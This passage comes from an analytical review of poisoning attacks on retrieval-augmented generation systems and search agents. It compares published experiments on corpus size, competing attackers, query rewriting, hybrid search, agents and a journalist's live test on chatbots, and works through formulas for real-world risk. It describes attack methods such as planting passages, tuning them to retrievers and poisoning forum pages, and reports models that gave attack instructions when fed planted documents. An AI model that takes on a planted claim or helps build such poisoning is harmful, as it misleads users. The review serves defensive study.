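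Wide coverage gives less protection when a fact can change. A hundred articles naming last year's chief executive don't contradict a false report that she resigned yesterday. CorruptRAG makes this kind of claim, which may be one reason CorruptRAG-AK kept at least half of its success rate on four of the five medium corpora and nearly half on the fifth.

### The same attack in two collections

The subject of a collection also affects which passages compete for retrieval. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran the same attacks with the same embedding model on a specialised collection and a general one. The specialised collection has 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. The general collection has 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

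The attacker plants two documents for each target question. One is mostly legitimate text on a related subject, and the other contains the harmful instructions. Thornton counted an attack as successful only if both documents reached the top results for the target question and the attack was stealthy, meaning that the planted documents appeared for fewer than 30% of the scenario's five harmless questions. The table shows nine trials per collection, with ten documents retrieved.

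| Collection | Both documents retrieved | Stealthy | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| FEVER | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

On Wikipedia, the planted documents appeared for the target question every time, but also for 50% to 70% of the harmless questions. According to Thornton, security terms are unusual in a general collection, so any question that contains one retrieves the planted text. On the security site, genuine documents use the same terms and compete with the planted ones to be retrieved.

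The planted documents were retrieved for the target question in every FEVER trial, so the zero recorded there doesn't show that users were safe. Thornton describes the corpus itself as the defence, but the documents' appearance elsewhere protects users only if somebody notices it. The retrieval results would fully satisfy an attacker who wants one wrong answer and doesn't mind being found later.

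A planted document also counts as stealthy if the retriever never returns it, even though the attack has then failed. In the three trials on the security site about bypassing a login system, the planted documents were stealthy every time, but the pair never reached the top ten for the target question.

Nine trials are few, and they cover only three scenarios. Another 25 trials on FEVER again gave 100% retrieval and no stealth, but they used a sample of 2,000 articles. With so little competing text, the planted documents appeared for 92% to 100% of harmless questions on average, more than in the full collection. In 50 trials on the security site with only five documents retrieved, both planted documents appeared in 38% and the attack met both conditions in 6%. The stealth rate for these trials is unreliable because the paper reports it as 62% in one table and 48% in another.

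All of the scenarios were about computer security, so the two collections differ in whether they cover the attack's subject as well as in how specialised they are. A false claim about a medieval king might stand out on the security site and blend in on Wikipedia. Thornton's results are therefore better evidence about the effect of matching an attack to a collection's usual subject than about the difference between technical and general collections.

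The same difference affected detection. A filter that looks for rare words scored 0.40 on FEVER and 0.01 on the security site, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the poison it catches with how often its alarms are correct. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopaedia but common in writing about security. An operator of a specialised collection can't assume that a filter tested on Wikipedia will work on that collection.

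A third collection held 156,777 documents from a network security company. Attack documents prepared for other collections never appeared in the results in three scenarios, while those prepared with the target system's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three. Thornton changed the documents and the embedding model together, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference.

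### Poisoning every question at once

Poisoned passages written for different questions can also interfere with each other in a small corpus with many targets. This is unlikely in the tests by Zou and colleagues, who attacked ten questions at a time in a corpus of millions. Sung and colleagues compared attacking one question at a time with attacking every question at once, using five poisoned documents per question. Poison made up 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus in the first case, and 22% and 31% in the second.

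The table shows the average number of poisoned documents in the top ten and the share of questions for which at least one relevant genuine document remained there.

| Collection and retriever | Poisoned documents, one target | Poisoned documents, all targets | Genuine evidence, no attack | Genuine evidence, one target | Genuine evidence, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 80% | 74% | 55% |
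| SciFact, LSA | 5.0 | 7.2 | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| SciFact, hybrid | 5.0 | 6.3 | 66% | 55% | 41% |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 68% | 62% | 55% |
| NFCorpus, LSA | 3.6 | 7.2 | 56% | 50% | 33% |
| NFCorpus, hybrid | 4.2 | 6.2 | 62% | 55% | 52% |

Each question has only five poisoned documents, so when a search returns more than five, some were written for other questions. On SciFact with the hybrid retriever, these extra documents more than doubled the loss of genuine evidence, from 12 points to 25. They can also displace the poisoned documents written for the question being asked. On NFCorpus with LSA, the share of questions for which the search returned poisoned documents written for that question fell by about two points, while the total number of poisoned documents in the top ten doubled.

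A success rate from such a test is hard to apply to an attacker with a single target. Losing genuine evidence helps the attacker, but poison about another subject doesn't support the attacker's chosen answer and may distract the generator from it. Sung and colleagues tested only retrieval, so the net effect on answers is unknown. The problem could also affect ToxicRAG's test on Natural Questions, where the attacker wrote nearly half of the corpus.

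One result doesn't fit this account. On NFCorpus with BM25, the share of questions that retrieved their own poison rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when all the other poison was added. Sung and colleagues kept the scoring statistics fixed, so adding competitors can't have improved a document's rank by changing its score. The rise might come from how the software orders documents with equal scores, but the paper doesn't discuss the rise.

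### Competing attackers

Several attackers may also want different answers to the same question. For example, rival parties might target a question about an election, or rival manufacturers a question about the best games console. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks against each other on 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with Contriever as the retriever and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator.

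In each round, between two and seven attackers poisoned one question, each with a different wrong answer. Chen and colleagues repeated the round with every possible assignment of answers to attackers, so that no attack benefited from an easier falsehood. From the outcomes they estimated a strength $\theta$ for each attack with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from individual contests. It gives the probability that attack $i$ beats attack $j$ as

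$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

| Attack | ASR alone | ASR in competition | F1 alone | F1 in competition | Strength $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
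| Corpus poisoning | 41% | 6% | 0.85 | 0.28 | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.01 | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.02 | −0.56 |

GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG were three points apart when each attacked alone and 45 points apart when they competed. GASLITE, which uses the retriever's gradients to tune its text, took nearly all of the retrieved places. A copy of the question is good enough when the competing text doesn't resemble the question, but when several attackers all match it closely, small differences in score decide which texts are retrieved. Access to the retriever can therefore help an attacker much more in a crowded corpus than it appears to in the usual tests. It is uncertain how much GASLITE's lead depends on Contriever, which is unusually easy to manipulate.

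Chen and colleagues conclude that single-attacker ASR doesn't predict which attack wins when several compete. In 1,000 simulated rounds, it was an unreliable guide to the winner, especially when the attacks were closely matched. It did predict the overall ranking well, though not the margins. The only change in the table's order is that AdvDecoding overtakes black-box PoisonedRAG.

Those contests contain clearer reversals. With only two attackers, corpus poisoning beat both versions of PoisonedRAG, although its ASR when attacking alone was at least 32 points lower. The order also changed more when Chen and colleagues tested paraphrases of the target questions. White-box PoisonedRAG then had the highest ASR when attacking alone, at 87%, but ranked fourth for strength in competition, behind its own black-box version.

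Knowing what a rival attacker has planted can help. ContentPoison succeeded for 36% of questions when used alone and 10% when it competed with corpus poisoning at the same time. It succeeded for none when the attacker using it planted text first, and for 40% when that attacker went second and could read the rival's text. These figures come from only 20 questions because ContentPoison needs a lot of computation.

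Competition makes each attacker less successful but doesn't necessarily make users safer, because they still get a false answer if any attacker succeeds. If every number of attackers from two to seven was equally likely, the success rates in the table imply an average of about 0.6 successful attackers per round, so users would have received a planted answer in up to about 60% of rounds.

Questions that attract several attackers are also likely to attract honest writers. The experiment used Natural Questions, where most questions have one correct passage in the top five, so it measured how false passages compete when there is very little correct text. For questions about an election or a popular product, attackers would compete both with each other and with a large amount of genuine text. Neither this study nor RAG Security Bench tested that combination.

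## Test systems compared with deployed systems

Most published attacks target systems much simpler than the products people use. In these systems, one retriever searches the collection once and gives five passages to a model, which produces a short factual answer in a single call. Xu and colleagues' survey of secure RAG divides the process into six stages, from the external sources to the delivery of the response, and a deployed system may add steps at almost any of them. The table shows how common additions should affect the retrieval and generation conditions.

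| Addition | Chance that the system retrieves the poisoned passage | Chance that a retrieved passage changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's question | Lower if the passage copies the original wording | Lower if the passage refers to the exact question |
| Hybrid search (word matching plus embeddings) | Lower for text tuned only for embeddings | No direct effect |
| Reranking (a second model reorders the first results) | Higher or lower | No direct effect |
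| Ranking by source | Lower for an unknown site, higher for a trusted one | Higher if the model trusts the site |
| More passages | Higher | Lower if the extra passages contain the correct answer |
| Searching only when necessary | Zero when the system skips the search | No direct effect |
| Repeated searches | Higher, because each search is another opportunity | Higher or lower, depending on what the later searches find |
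| Citations | No direct effect | No direct effect, but users can check the source |

### Why PoisonedRAG fell from 97% to 62%

Even on the simple system, the result depends heavily on which language model writes the poisoned passages and which one is the generator under attack. RAG Security Bench used GPT-4o-mini for both and reported a 62% success rate for PoisonedRAG, compared with the original 97%. Because PaLM 2 had been withdrawn, Zhang and colleagues examined the gap by re-running the attack with other pairs of models. The table gives the black-box results on Natural Questions.

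| Model that writes the passages | GPT-4o-mini answers | GPT-4.1-mini answers | GPT-4 answers | GPT-4.1 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73% | 72% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 84% | 81% | 84% |

The model that wrote the false passages affected the success rate more than the model that generated the answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, a better writer raised the success rate by 22 points. The four generators differed by only three points when GPT-4.1 was the writer. Retrieval hardly changed, with F1 between 0.92 and 0.98 in the re-run. GPT-4o-mini was poor at writing false evidence and often failed to produce a passage that gave the target answer, even after the maximum number of attempts.

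Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly for its price. They estimate that the attack on Natural Questions costs about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. The attack covers 100 target questions, so GPT-4.1 costs about a dollar per question, which few serious attackers would find prohibitive. For such an attacker, 80% to 85% is a better estimate of the success rate on this test system than 62%. That is still below 88%, the lowest of the eight success rates in the original paper, so the choice of models may not explain the whole gap.

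### Newer generators and sceptical prompts

Zhang and colleagues also tested ten generators from 2025 or earlier. All were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer.

Thornton tested newer models on 15 scenarios about computer security. Each model received five harmless documents and the two planted ones, so the test assumes that retrieval has succeeded. GPT-5.3 gave usable attack instructions in 7 of the 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. The 95% intervals are wide, about 25% to 70% for GPT-5.3 and 70% to 99% for Llama 4. An LLM judge separately rated how unsafe the answers were and found a violation in one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 15 answers and in 14 of Llama 4's. These attacks ask for harmful instructions, which safety training teaches models to refuse, so the results may not apply to attacks that plant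 a false date or name, which looks harmless.

When an attack plants false facts, the system prompt can matter as much as the model. The single-passage attacks that Zhurekbay and colleagues compared succeeded on 55% to 92% of Natural Questions items with GPT-5.2. Success fell to between 13% and 20% with InstructRAG, a prompt that tells the model to explain how the passages support its answer and judge whether they are helpful. It fell to between 4% and 9% with AstuteRAG, which has the model write down what it already knows and reconcile this with the passages. Both methods were less effective with some other models. InstructRAG reduced the success of the DenialRAG attack on Mistral-7B only from 89% to 86%, and with AstuteRAG, GPT-5-mini still gave the attacker's answer to 44% to 68% of the questions.

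A product that uses GPT-5.2 could therefore be very vulnerable or fairly resistant, depending on instructions that outsiders usually can't see. The test also favours prompts that make the model rely on its own knowledge, because Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Those prompts can't help much with facts newer than the model's training.

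### Query rewriting and conversations

Many systems rewrite a question before searching, for example to correct it or add missing context. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, paraphrasing the question lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 12 points. Newer single-passage attacks show similar losses. When Zhurekbay and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each question first, DenialRAG's average success rate over six generators fell from 78% to 66% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG's fell from 55% to 49%, while prompt injection's rose from 72% to 74%.

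Questions in a conversation need more rewriting, since a user may ask "And who runs it now?" after several questions about a company. To simulate this, Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn each target question into a five-turn conversation. The last turn asked for the same fact, but with pronouns in place of the important names. The system used the earlier turns to rewrite the last question and searched with the rewritten version. The table compares this test with the single-question test, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

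| Attack | ASR, single question | ASR, conversation | F1, single question | F1, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 44% | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 34% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 48% | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Every attack's passages were retrieved less often because the rewritten question no longer matched the text the attacker had copied. This could explain the whole decline for PoisonedRAG. Prompt injection also failed after retrieval. Its passages still filled about half of the top five results, so they must have reached the generator for at least half of the questions, but they could have succeeded in at most a third of those cases. A likely reason is that the planted instruction tells the model how to answer one particular question, which the user's last message no longer contains.

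The simulated conversations may make the attacks look weaker than they are. The model that wrote them had the correct answer, so the assistant's earlier replies could contain evidence for it. In a real conversation, an earlier reply might instead repeat a poisoned claim, and the generator's input would then contain the claim twice.

The conversation results for attacks that cause refusals are hard to use. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the three trigger attacks had success rates of 69% to 73%, although their F1 was 0.00. The model evidently would have declined to answer most of these questions without an attack.

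### Hybrid search, reranking and source ranking

Hybrid search makes a poisoned passage compete on two scores. In Thornton's version, the system rescales the embedding score $\hat v$ and the BM25 score $\hat b$ to run from 0 to 1 for each question, and ranks documents by

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d).$$

On the Security Stack Exchange collection, an attacker who tuned the two planted documents only for their embeddings got both into the top five in 19 of 50 trials. With hybrid search, this never happened at $\alpha$ values of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, though zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Adding more keywords to the planted documents didn't help the attacker in any of 25 variations.

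Thornton calls hybrid search an effective defence, but when the attacker tuned the two planted documents for both of its scores, both documents reached the top results in 20% to 44% of trials. That test used a sample of 2,000 documents, so it can't show how often the attack would work on the full collection of 67,941. On a similar sample of Wikipedia articles, both planted documents reached the top results in all 25 trials, even with hybrid search.

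Hybrid search does little to stop PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker, because a passage that begins with the user's question scores highly on both keyword match and embedding similarity. Hybrid search mainly stops attackers who have the retriever's parameters and exploit peculiarities of its embeddings.

The effect of a reranker is harder to assess. A reranker usually reads the question and a candidate passage together, while a retriever that compares embeddings processes them separately. The reranker might rank a passage lower because it repeats the question without real evidence, or higher because it appears to answer the question so directly. PoisonedRAG had low success rates in the RIPRAG experiments, where the system had a reranker. However, the attacker could plant only one document, and there was no comparison without a reranker, so the results don't show how much the reranker contributed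 to the low rates.

Products that search the web also depend on a search engine's ranking, so the attacker in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) has to publish a page and get it to rank well. An attacker can avoid this by adding text to a page that already ranks well. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that such text benefits from the page's existing ranking and credibility, so filtering out new domains does not stop it.

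### More passages and fewer searches

Retrieving more passages (a larger $k$) made little difference to most attacks on the original Natural Questions corpus. On the expanded corpora in RAG Security Bench, a larger $k$ brought in more poisoned passages but also more correct ones, so most attacks did not become more successful. On the medium corpus, however, the two versions of CorruptRAG became more successful as $k$ rose.

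Zhang and colleagues took attacks written for the simple system and ran them, unchanged, on several more complicated designs, some of which can decide not to search. SuRe drafts several candidate answers, summarises the evidence for each and picks the best. Adaptive-RAG uses a classifier to decide whether a question needs a search. IRCoT keeps searching until its response contains an answer, and RQ-RAG splits a question into smaller ones. FLARE first answers without searching, and searches only if the model assigns a low probability to its own answer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions.

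| Design | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Prompt injection, black-box | CorruptRAG-AK | Planted instruction to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system | 62% | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| SuRe | 48% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 55% | 94% | 83% | 85% |
| IRCoT | 60% | 94% | 87% | 85% |
| RQ-RAG | 70% | 71% | 73% | 2% |
| FLARE | 11% | 4% | 12% | 2% |

IRCoT's ability to search again gave it almost no protection, probably because the poisoned passages supplied an answer on the first search and the system stopped there. Like FLARE, Adaptive-RAG can skip the search, but it was nearly as vulnerable as the simple system, presumably because its classifier sent most of these questions to the retriever.

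FLARE resists poisoning because it uses the collection less, but this also means it benefits less from correct passages. Under PoisonedRAG on the original corpus, it answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for the simple system. Under the same attack on the large expanded corpus, where correct passages are plentiful, it answered 77% correctly, compared with 89% for the simple system. FLARE also depends on the model already knowing the answer, which is plausible for the old Wikipedia facts in Natural Questions. For a question about this morning's news, the system must either search and risk retrieving poisoned passages or give an answer that may be out of date.

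### Agents

Attacks also work against agents, but the benchmark's test gives the attacker unusually good access. Zhang and colleagues used an agent that answers questions using 10,000 stored examples, each indexed by the embedding of a question. The attacker adds false examples indexed by the embedding of the target question, which practically guarantees retrieval. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 25% of the questions with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while CorruptRAG-AK ranged from 51% to 94% across seven models. The questions come from StrategyQA and have yes-or-no answers, so an agent that reasons badly will often give the attacker's answer by accident. Zhang and colleagues selected the 100 questions at random and do not describe removing those the agent already got wrong.

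Agents that search the web repeatedly are closer to current products. If each of $n$ searches independently has a probability $e$ of returning a poisoned page, the chance of at least one exposure is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

If each search independently has a probability $e=0.1$ of retrieving one of the attacker's pages, the chance that at least one of ten searches does so is 65%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search in several rounds, similarly notes that every round is another opportunity to retrieve a planted instruction. Real searches are not independent, however, because an agent chooses each one based on what it has already found. Further searches can turn up correct evidence, but they can also lead to more of the attacker's pages.

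*KidnapRAG* (2026) reports that repeated searching made agents more robust to simple poisoning, but also let an attacker use a series of documents to gradually change what the agent looked for. The attacker only needs to publish documents, and can learn from products that display their search queries and parts of their reasoning. *FORGE* (2026) describes a similar weakness in deep-research agents, which split a request into subtasks, search for each and write a long report. One false page retrieved early can influence the research plan, and later searches may then retrieve more poisoned pages.

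*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) explains why this is also difficult for an attacker. The agent writes its own queries after the first, so success in one search doesn't guarantee success in the next. The paper's attacker tampers with the retriever and plants no text, so the results provide little evidence of how well poisoning works, but an attacker who plants text faces the same obstacle.

One solution for an attacker is to plant many related pages. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes HAE-GEO, a test with 72,039 clean pages and 770 poisoned pages at each of three levels of attack. The poisoned pages are isolated at the lowest level, but at higher levels they cite each other and contain invented corroboration. They make up about 1% of the collection, a far larger share than PoisonedRAG needs for a known question.

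An attacker can also post on sites that the agents already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that reports on many common subjects consistently relied on the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. An attacker who can poison those pages may therefore not need to know the user's wording or the agent's queries. When they poisoned an entire subreddit, a Reddit forum on one subject, the agents' reports cited the poison in 30% to 53% of cases, even though it made up only 0.5% to 4% of the retrieved content. However, few outsiders could rewrite a whole forum, and a citation doesn't prove that the report adopted the false claim.

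Research on such agents is recent and uneven. *Architecture Matters* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had previously tested poisoning against agentic or recursive systems. This overlooks RAG Security Bench, which had tested an agent and designs that search repeatedly, though with attacks written for a single search.

### Tests on products and real incidents

Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, ran the simplest test on commercial products. In early 2026, he published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that did not exist. He reports in Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within 24 hours. Claude did not, and the other chatbots' answers sometimes included a note that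 the article might be a joke.

Germain had no access to any of these systems. He needed only a website, and he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that it doesn't get much traffic. The test shows that one page can pass through indexing, ranking and generation in several products within a day. It doesn't give a success rate, because he didn't ask a fixed set of questions a fixed number of times. He also chose a subject that hardly anyone else had written about, so his page had almost no competition.

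The result changed after other people wrote about it. According to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, ChatGPT later answered the same kind of question with a list of well-known technology journalists. After further prompting, it mentioned Germain's claim but attributed it to a single misleading or humorous source. It also linked to his post and several follow-ups. OpenAI may have changed the product, but the follow-ups alone could explain the difference, since they gave the system text that contradicted the claim.

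The live tests by Choi and colleagues are more systematic but very small. The MIRAGE demonstration with GPT-5 bypassed the search engine's ranking, and Chang and colleagues attacked agents they had set up themselves. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes a study of which sources OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents retrieve and cite, but the study did not attack either agent from start to finish. None of these tests can show how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use of a product.

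There is even less evidence of malicious use. Germain began his test after a tip that people were already manipulating chatbots in this way "across the whole Internet", but a tip can't show how many people do so, how often they succeed or whether anybody has suffered harm. Investigators also can't identify an attack from a false answer alone, because the model may have made the mistake itself or repeated an honest error from a website. They would need the passages that the system retrieved for that answer and evidence that somebody had planted one of them.

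## Estimating real risk from laboratory results

A laboratory success rate is the chance that an attack works once the attacker has everything the test supplied. Outside the laboratory, the attacker has to obtain those things first. The poisoned text must enter the corpus and still be there when a user asks the question. The retriever must then return it for the question as the user words it, and the generator must adopt its claim. If $W$ stands for the text being in the corpus at that moment, and $E$ and $A$ again stand for exposure and the target answer, the chance of success is

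$$P(W)\,P(E\mid W)\,P(A\mid E).$$

The product leaves out target answers that the system would have given without any poison.

Most attack papers measure the last two terms and set $P(W)$ to 1. In the MIRAGE paper, Chen and colleagues try to drop every assumption about the attacker except the ability to insert a document into the data the target collects. This assumption predates retrieval poisoning. Carlini and colleagues cite dozens of papers on training data that start by presuming an attacker can change the data. They suggest that neglecting how an attacker would do this may be one reason they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

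Tests of planted instructions often set $P(E \mid W)$ to 1 as well. Chang and colleagues describe tests that put the malicious text in the user's latest email and then have the user ask about the latest email. Fixing one term is a reasonable way to study the others, but the result is a conditional probability, which a reader can't treat as a risk without the missing term.

### A worked example

Published studies give figures for all three terms. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed Wikipedia edits would survive into a snapshot. For an attacker who publishes a web page that a search engine is certain to index, that figure becomes 100%. Sung and colleagues found that an attacker who knew two words of a long question got a planted document retrieved for 39.5% of such questions. Knowing four words raised this to 89.5%. Dahal and Xiong found that an undefended system endorsed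 the false answer to 35% of HotpotQA questions when there was one poisoned passage per question.

| Route and knowledge | In the corpus | Retrieved | Adopted | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edit, two known words | 6.5% | 39.5% | 35% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia edit, four known words | 6.5% | 89.5% | 35% | 2.0% |
| Attacker's own page, two known words | 100% | 39.5% | 35% | 14% |
| Attacker's own page, four known words | 100% | 89.5% | 35% | 31% |

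These products show how much the result depends on the assumptions, and they don't estimate actual risk. The figures come from different systems and different numbers of poisoned texts. Sung and colleagues planted five documents per question and looked at the top ten results, while Dahal and Xiong planted one passage and looked at the top five. The 35% is also a share of all questions, including any for which the poisoned passage was not retrieved.

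Correcting a single mismatch can change the estimate substantially. When Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per question, as Sung and colleagues did, endorsement rose from 35% to 77%. That would raise the last row of the table from 31% to 69%. If the nine outputs that the judge labelled "uncertain" in the one-passage test were all endorsements, the 31% would rise to 39%.

In this example, replacing the edit with the attacker's own page multiplies the product by about 15, while knowing two more words multiplies it by about 2.3. An attacker gains most by improving the smallest term, because it has the most room to grow. A defender gains equally from halving any of the three terms.

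The product also doesn't show how unevenly the harm can be spread. Suppose that 1,000 users ask the question, each in their own words, and that the first row applies. On average, nine get a false answer. But in 93.5% of cases the edit doesn't survive and nobody is misled, and in the other 6.5% about 138 users are misled.

### Why the terms are not independent

Multiplying average rates gives the right answer only if the rates vary independently. They don't, partly because a change of wording can raise one rate and lower another. A passage that opens with the user's question is easy to retrieve but looks odd in an encyclopaedia, so an editor is more likely to remove it.

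An attack that does better at retrieval can also do worse at adoption. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,272 medical exam questions, using a corpus of medical textbooks. PoisonedRAG's documents filled all five retrieved places for every question, but the system's accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its usual 83% to 85%. The documents that Choi and colleagues wrote filled between 3.9 and 4.8 of the five places, depending on the retriever, and cut accuracy to between 37% and 52%. Their documents also described the correct answer as outdated. Multiplying the best published retrieval rate by the best published adoption rate may therefore give a success rate that no existing attack achieves.

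The choice of target, on the other hand, can move all three terms in the same direction. An obscure subject has few editors watching it and few competing passages, and the generator probably learned little about it in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each term is 80% for half of all facts and 10% for the other half. Each term then averages 45%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 9%. The actual success rate is about 26%, because the attack succeeds for 51% of the obscure facts and almost none of the others. Multiplying averages from separate studies can therefore make an attack look much weaker than it is, even if every study is accurate.

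### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an attacker makes $n = 20$ edits and each has a $p = 6.5\%$ chance of surviving into a snapshot, the chance that the snapshot contains at least one false passage is about 74%.

That is the chance of getting text into the corpus, not of changing an answer. If each of the 20 edits targeted a different question and had the 0.9% chance from the first row of the table, the chance of at least one false answer would be about 17%. If all 20 contained the same passage for the same question, the chance would be only about 10%, because the retriever and the generator would treat every copy the same way.

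Real edits aren't independent either. An editor who reverts a false claim may watch the article, protect it or block the account. If each failure halved the chance of the next attempt, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed only about 12% of the time. Attempts in the same snapshot can also fail together, because the attacker uses a single schedule to predict when many articles will be copied. If the snapshot runs faster than expected, many of the edits will be late.

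The 6.5% is an average over articles, so it also matters whether the attacker edits 20 articles or one article 20 times. In the extreme case, false edits would always survive in 6.5% of articles and never in the rest. Twenty attempts on one randomly chosen article would then have the same 6.5% chance of success as a single attempt. They would also take ten months, at one attempt per snapshot and two snapshots a month.

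Some kinds of dependence help the attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that repeated edits force editors to keep reverting the same text, which raises the chance that one edited version is online when Wikipedia copies the article. An attacker can also learn from each failure and use new accounts to avoid a block. The 74% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit.

### The case that laboratory figures overstate risk

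Choi and colleagues argue that most existing attacks depend on access to the retriever, which outsiders don't have in commercial systems. This is a fair criticism of attacks that can't work without the retriever's parameters. But an attacker who knows the question has much less need for that access, because black-box PoisonedRAG does about as well as the white-box version.

Choi and colleagues' own attack is also evidence against dismissing laboratory results on these grounds. It reached success rates of 82% to 84% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, without access to the retriever. However, they counted an attack as successful whenever a poisoned document was retrieved and the correct answer was missing from the output. The correct answer was missing for 42% to 52% of the questions even without an attack. The fall in accuracy, between 33 and 41 percentage points, is a better measure of the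 attack's effect and is less than half the reported success rate.

Chen and colleagues write in the MIRAGE paper that attacks which assume known questions or white-box access underestimate "the difficulty of real-world exploitation", and that short factual benchmarks don't resemble the long documents in deployed systems. Their own results only partly support this, because a single poisoned document often succeeded even when the attacker didn't know the exact question. It succeeded much less often when the attacker also didn't know which fact the question would be about.

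RAG Security Bench provides the best experimental evidence that laboratory results overstate real risk. In its tests, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on the medium Natural Questions corpus. The counterargument is that the added passages favoured the defender by repeating the target question, and that many real questions have only one or two good sources.

Zhang and colleagues also state in their introduction that attacks which optimise each poisoned text separately, such as CorruptRAG-AS, keep high success rates on the expanded corpora. Their results don't support this, because the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS fell to 14% on the medium Natural Questions corpus and 10% on the medium HotpotQA corpus. The claim fits the other variant, CorruptRAG-AK, better.

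Laboratory systems also tend to store a poisoned passage exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas *Confundo* (2026) argues that real systems do not index documents verbatim. A real system may split a page so that the copied question and the false answer end up in different passages, and neither would work well alone. An attacker who expects this can repeat both throughout the page. Tests on verbatim text may therefore overstate the success of existing attacks and also understate what a better-prepared attacker could do.

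### The case that they understate it

Researchers usually draw their target questions at random, but attackers can choose theirs. An 11% success rate means the attack worked for 11 of 100 questions, and an attacker who doesn't mind which falsehood spreads needs only those 11. An attacker can also choose the route into the corpus. In the Wikipedia edition that Carlini and colleagues found most vulnerable, 25.3% of edits would survive, which would raise the figure in the first row of the worked example from 0.9% to 3.5%.

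This freedom to choose a subject is less useful to an attacker with a fixed aim. Someone who wants to damage a particular bank can't switch to an easier subject. Easy subjects are often obscure, so few people ask about them and each successful attack may mislead hardly anyone. But a false accusation against a private person can do serious harm even if only an employer and a landlord ever ask about that person.

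Attack methods also improve, and a published success rate describes only one version of one method. In Chang and colleagues' tests, off-topic instructions were never retrieved until an optimised prefix raised their retrieval rate to close to 100% on most of the collections. The original rate of zero would have badly understated the risk. Systems change too, and an attack tuned to one product may fail after an update. Success rates from a fixed test system can't show whether attackers or defenders are improving faster.

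Finally, an attacker may need only a few successes. Planting text for 1,000 questions at a success rate of 0.9% would change about nine answers, which could be enough for a seller who wants product recommendations and does not care which questions produce them. But 1,000 pages cost more to produce than one and are easier to notice, and an operator who recognises the source can remove them all at once. A low success rate is therefore most likely to be enough when text is cheap to publish and the pages look unrelated.

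### Worst-case tests and forecasts

Much of this disagreement arises because a test can serve two purposes. Checking whether a defence holds means testing it against the strongest plausible attacker, while predicting how often attacks will succeed means testing against realistic ones.

PoisonedRAG justifies its white-box setting partly by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret. Only the key should need to be secret, because users can replace a stolen key far more easily than a whole design. Retrieval systems have no obvious counterpart to the key. An operator can't stop people from publishing text on the open web or guessing what users will ask, and an attacker may learn which retriever the system uses. Following the principle therefore means testing a defence against an attacker who knows the retriever, the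 defence and its settings.

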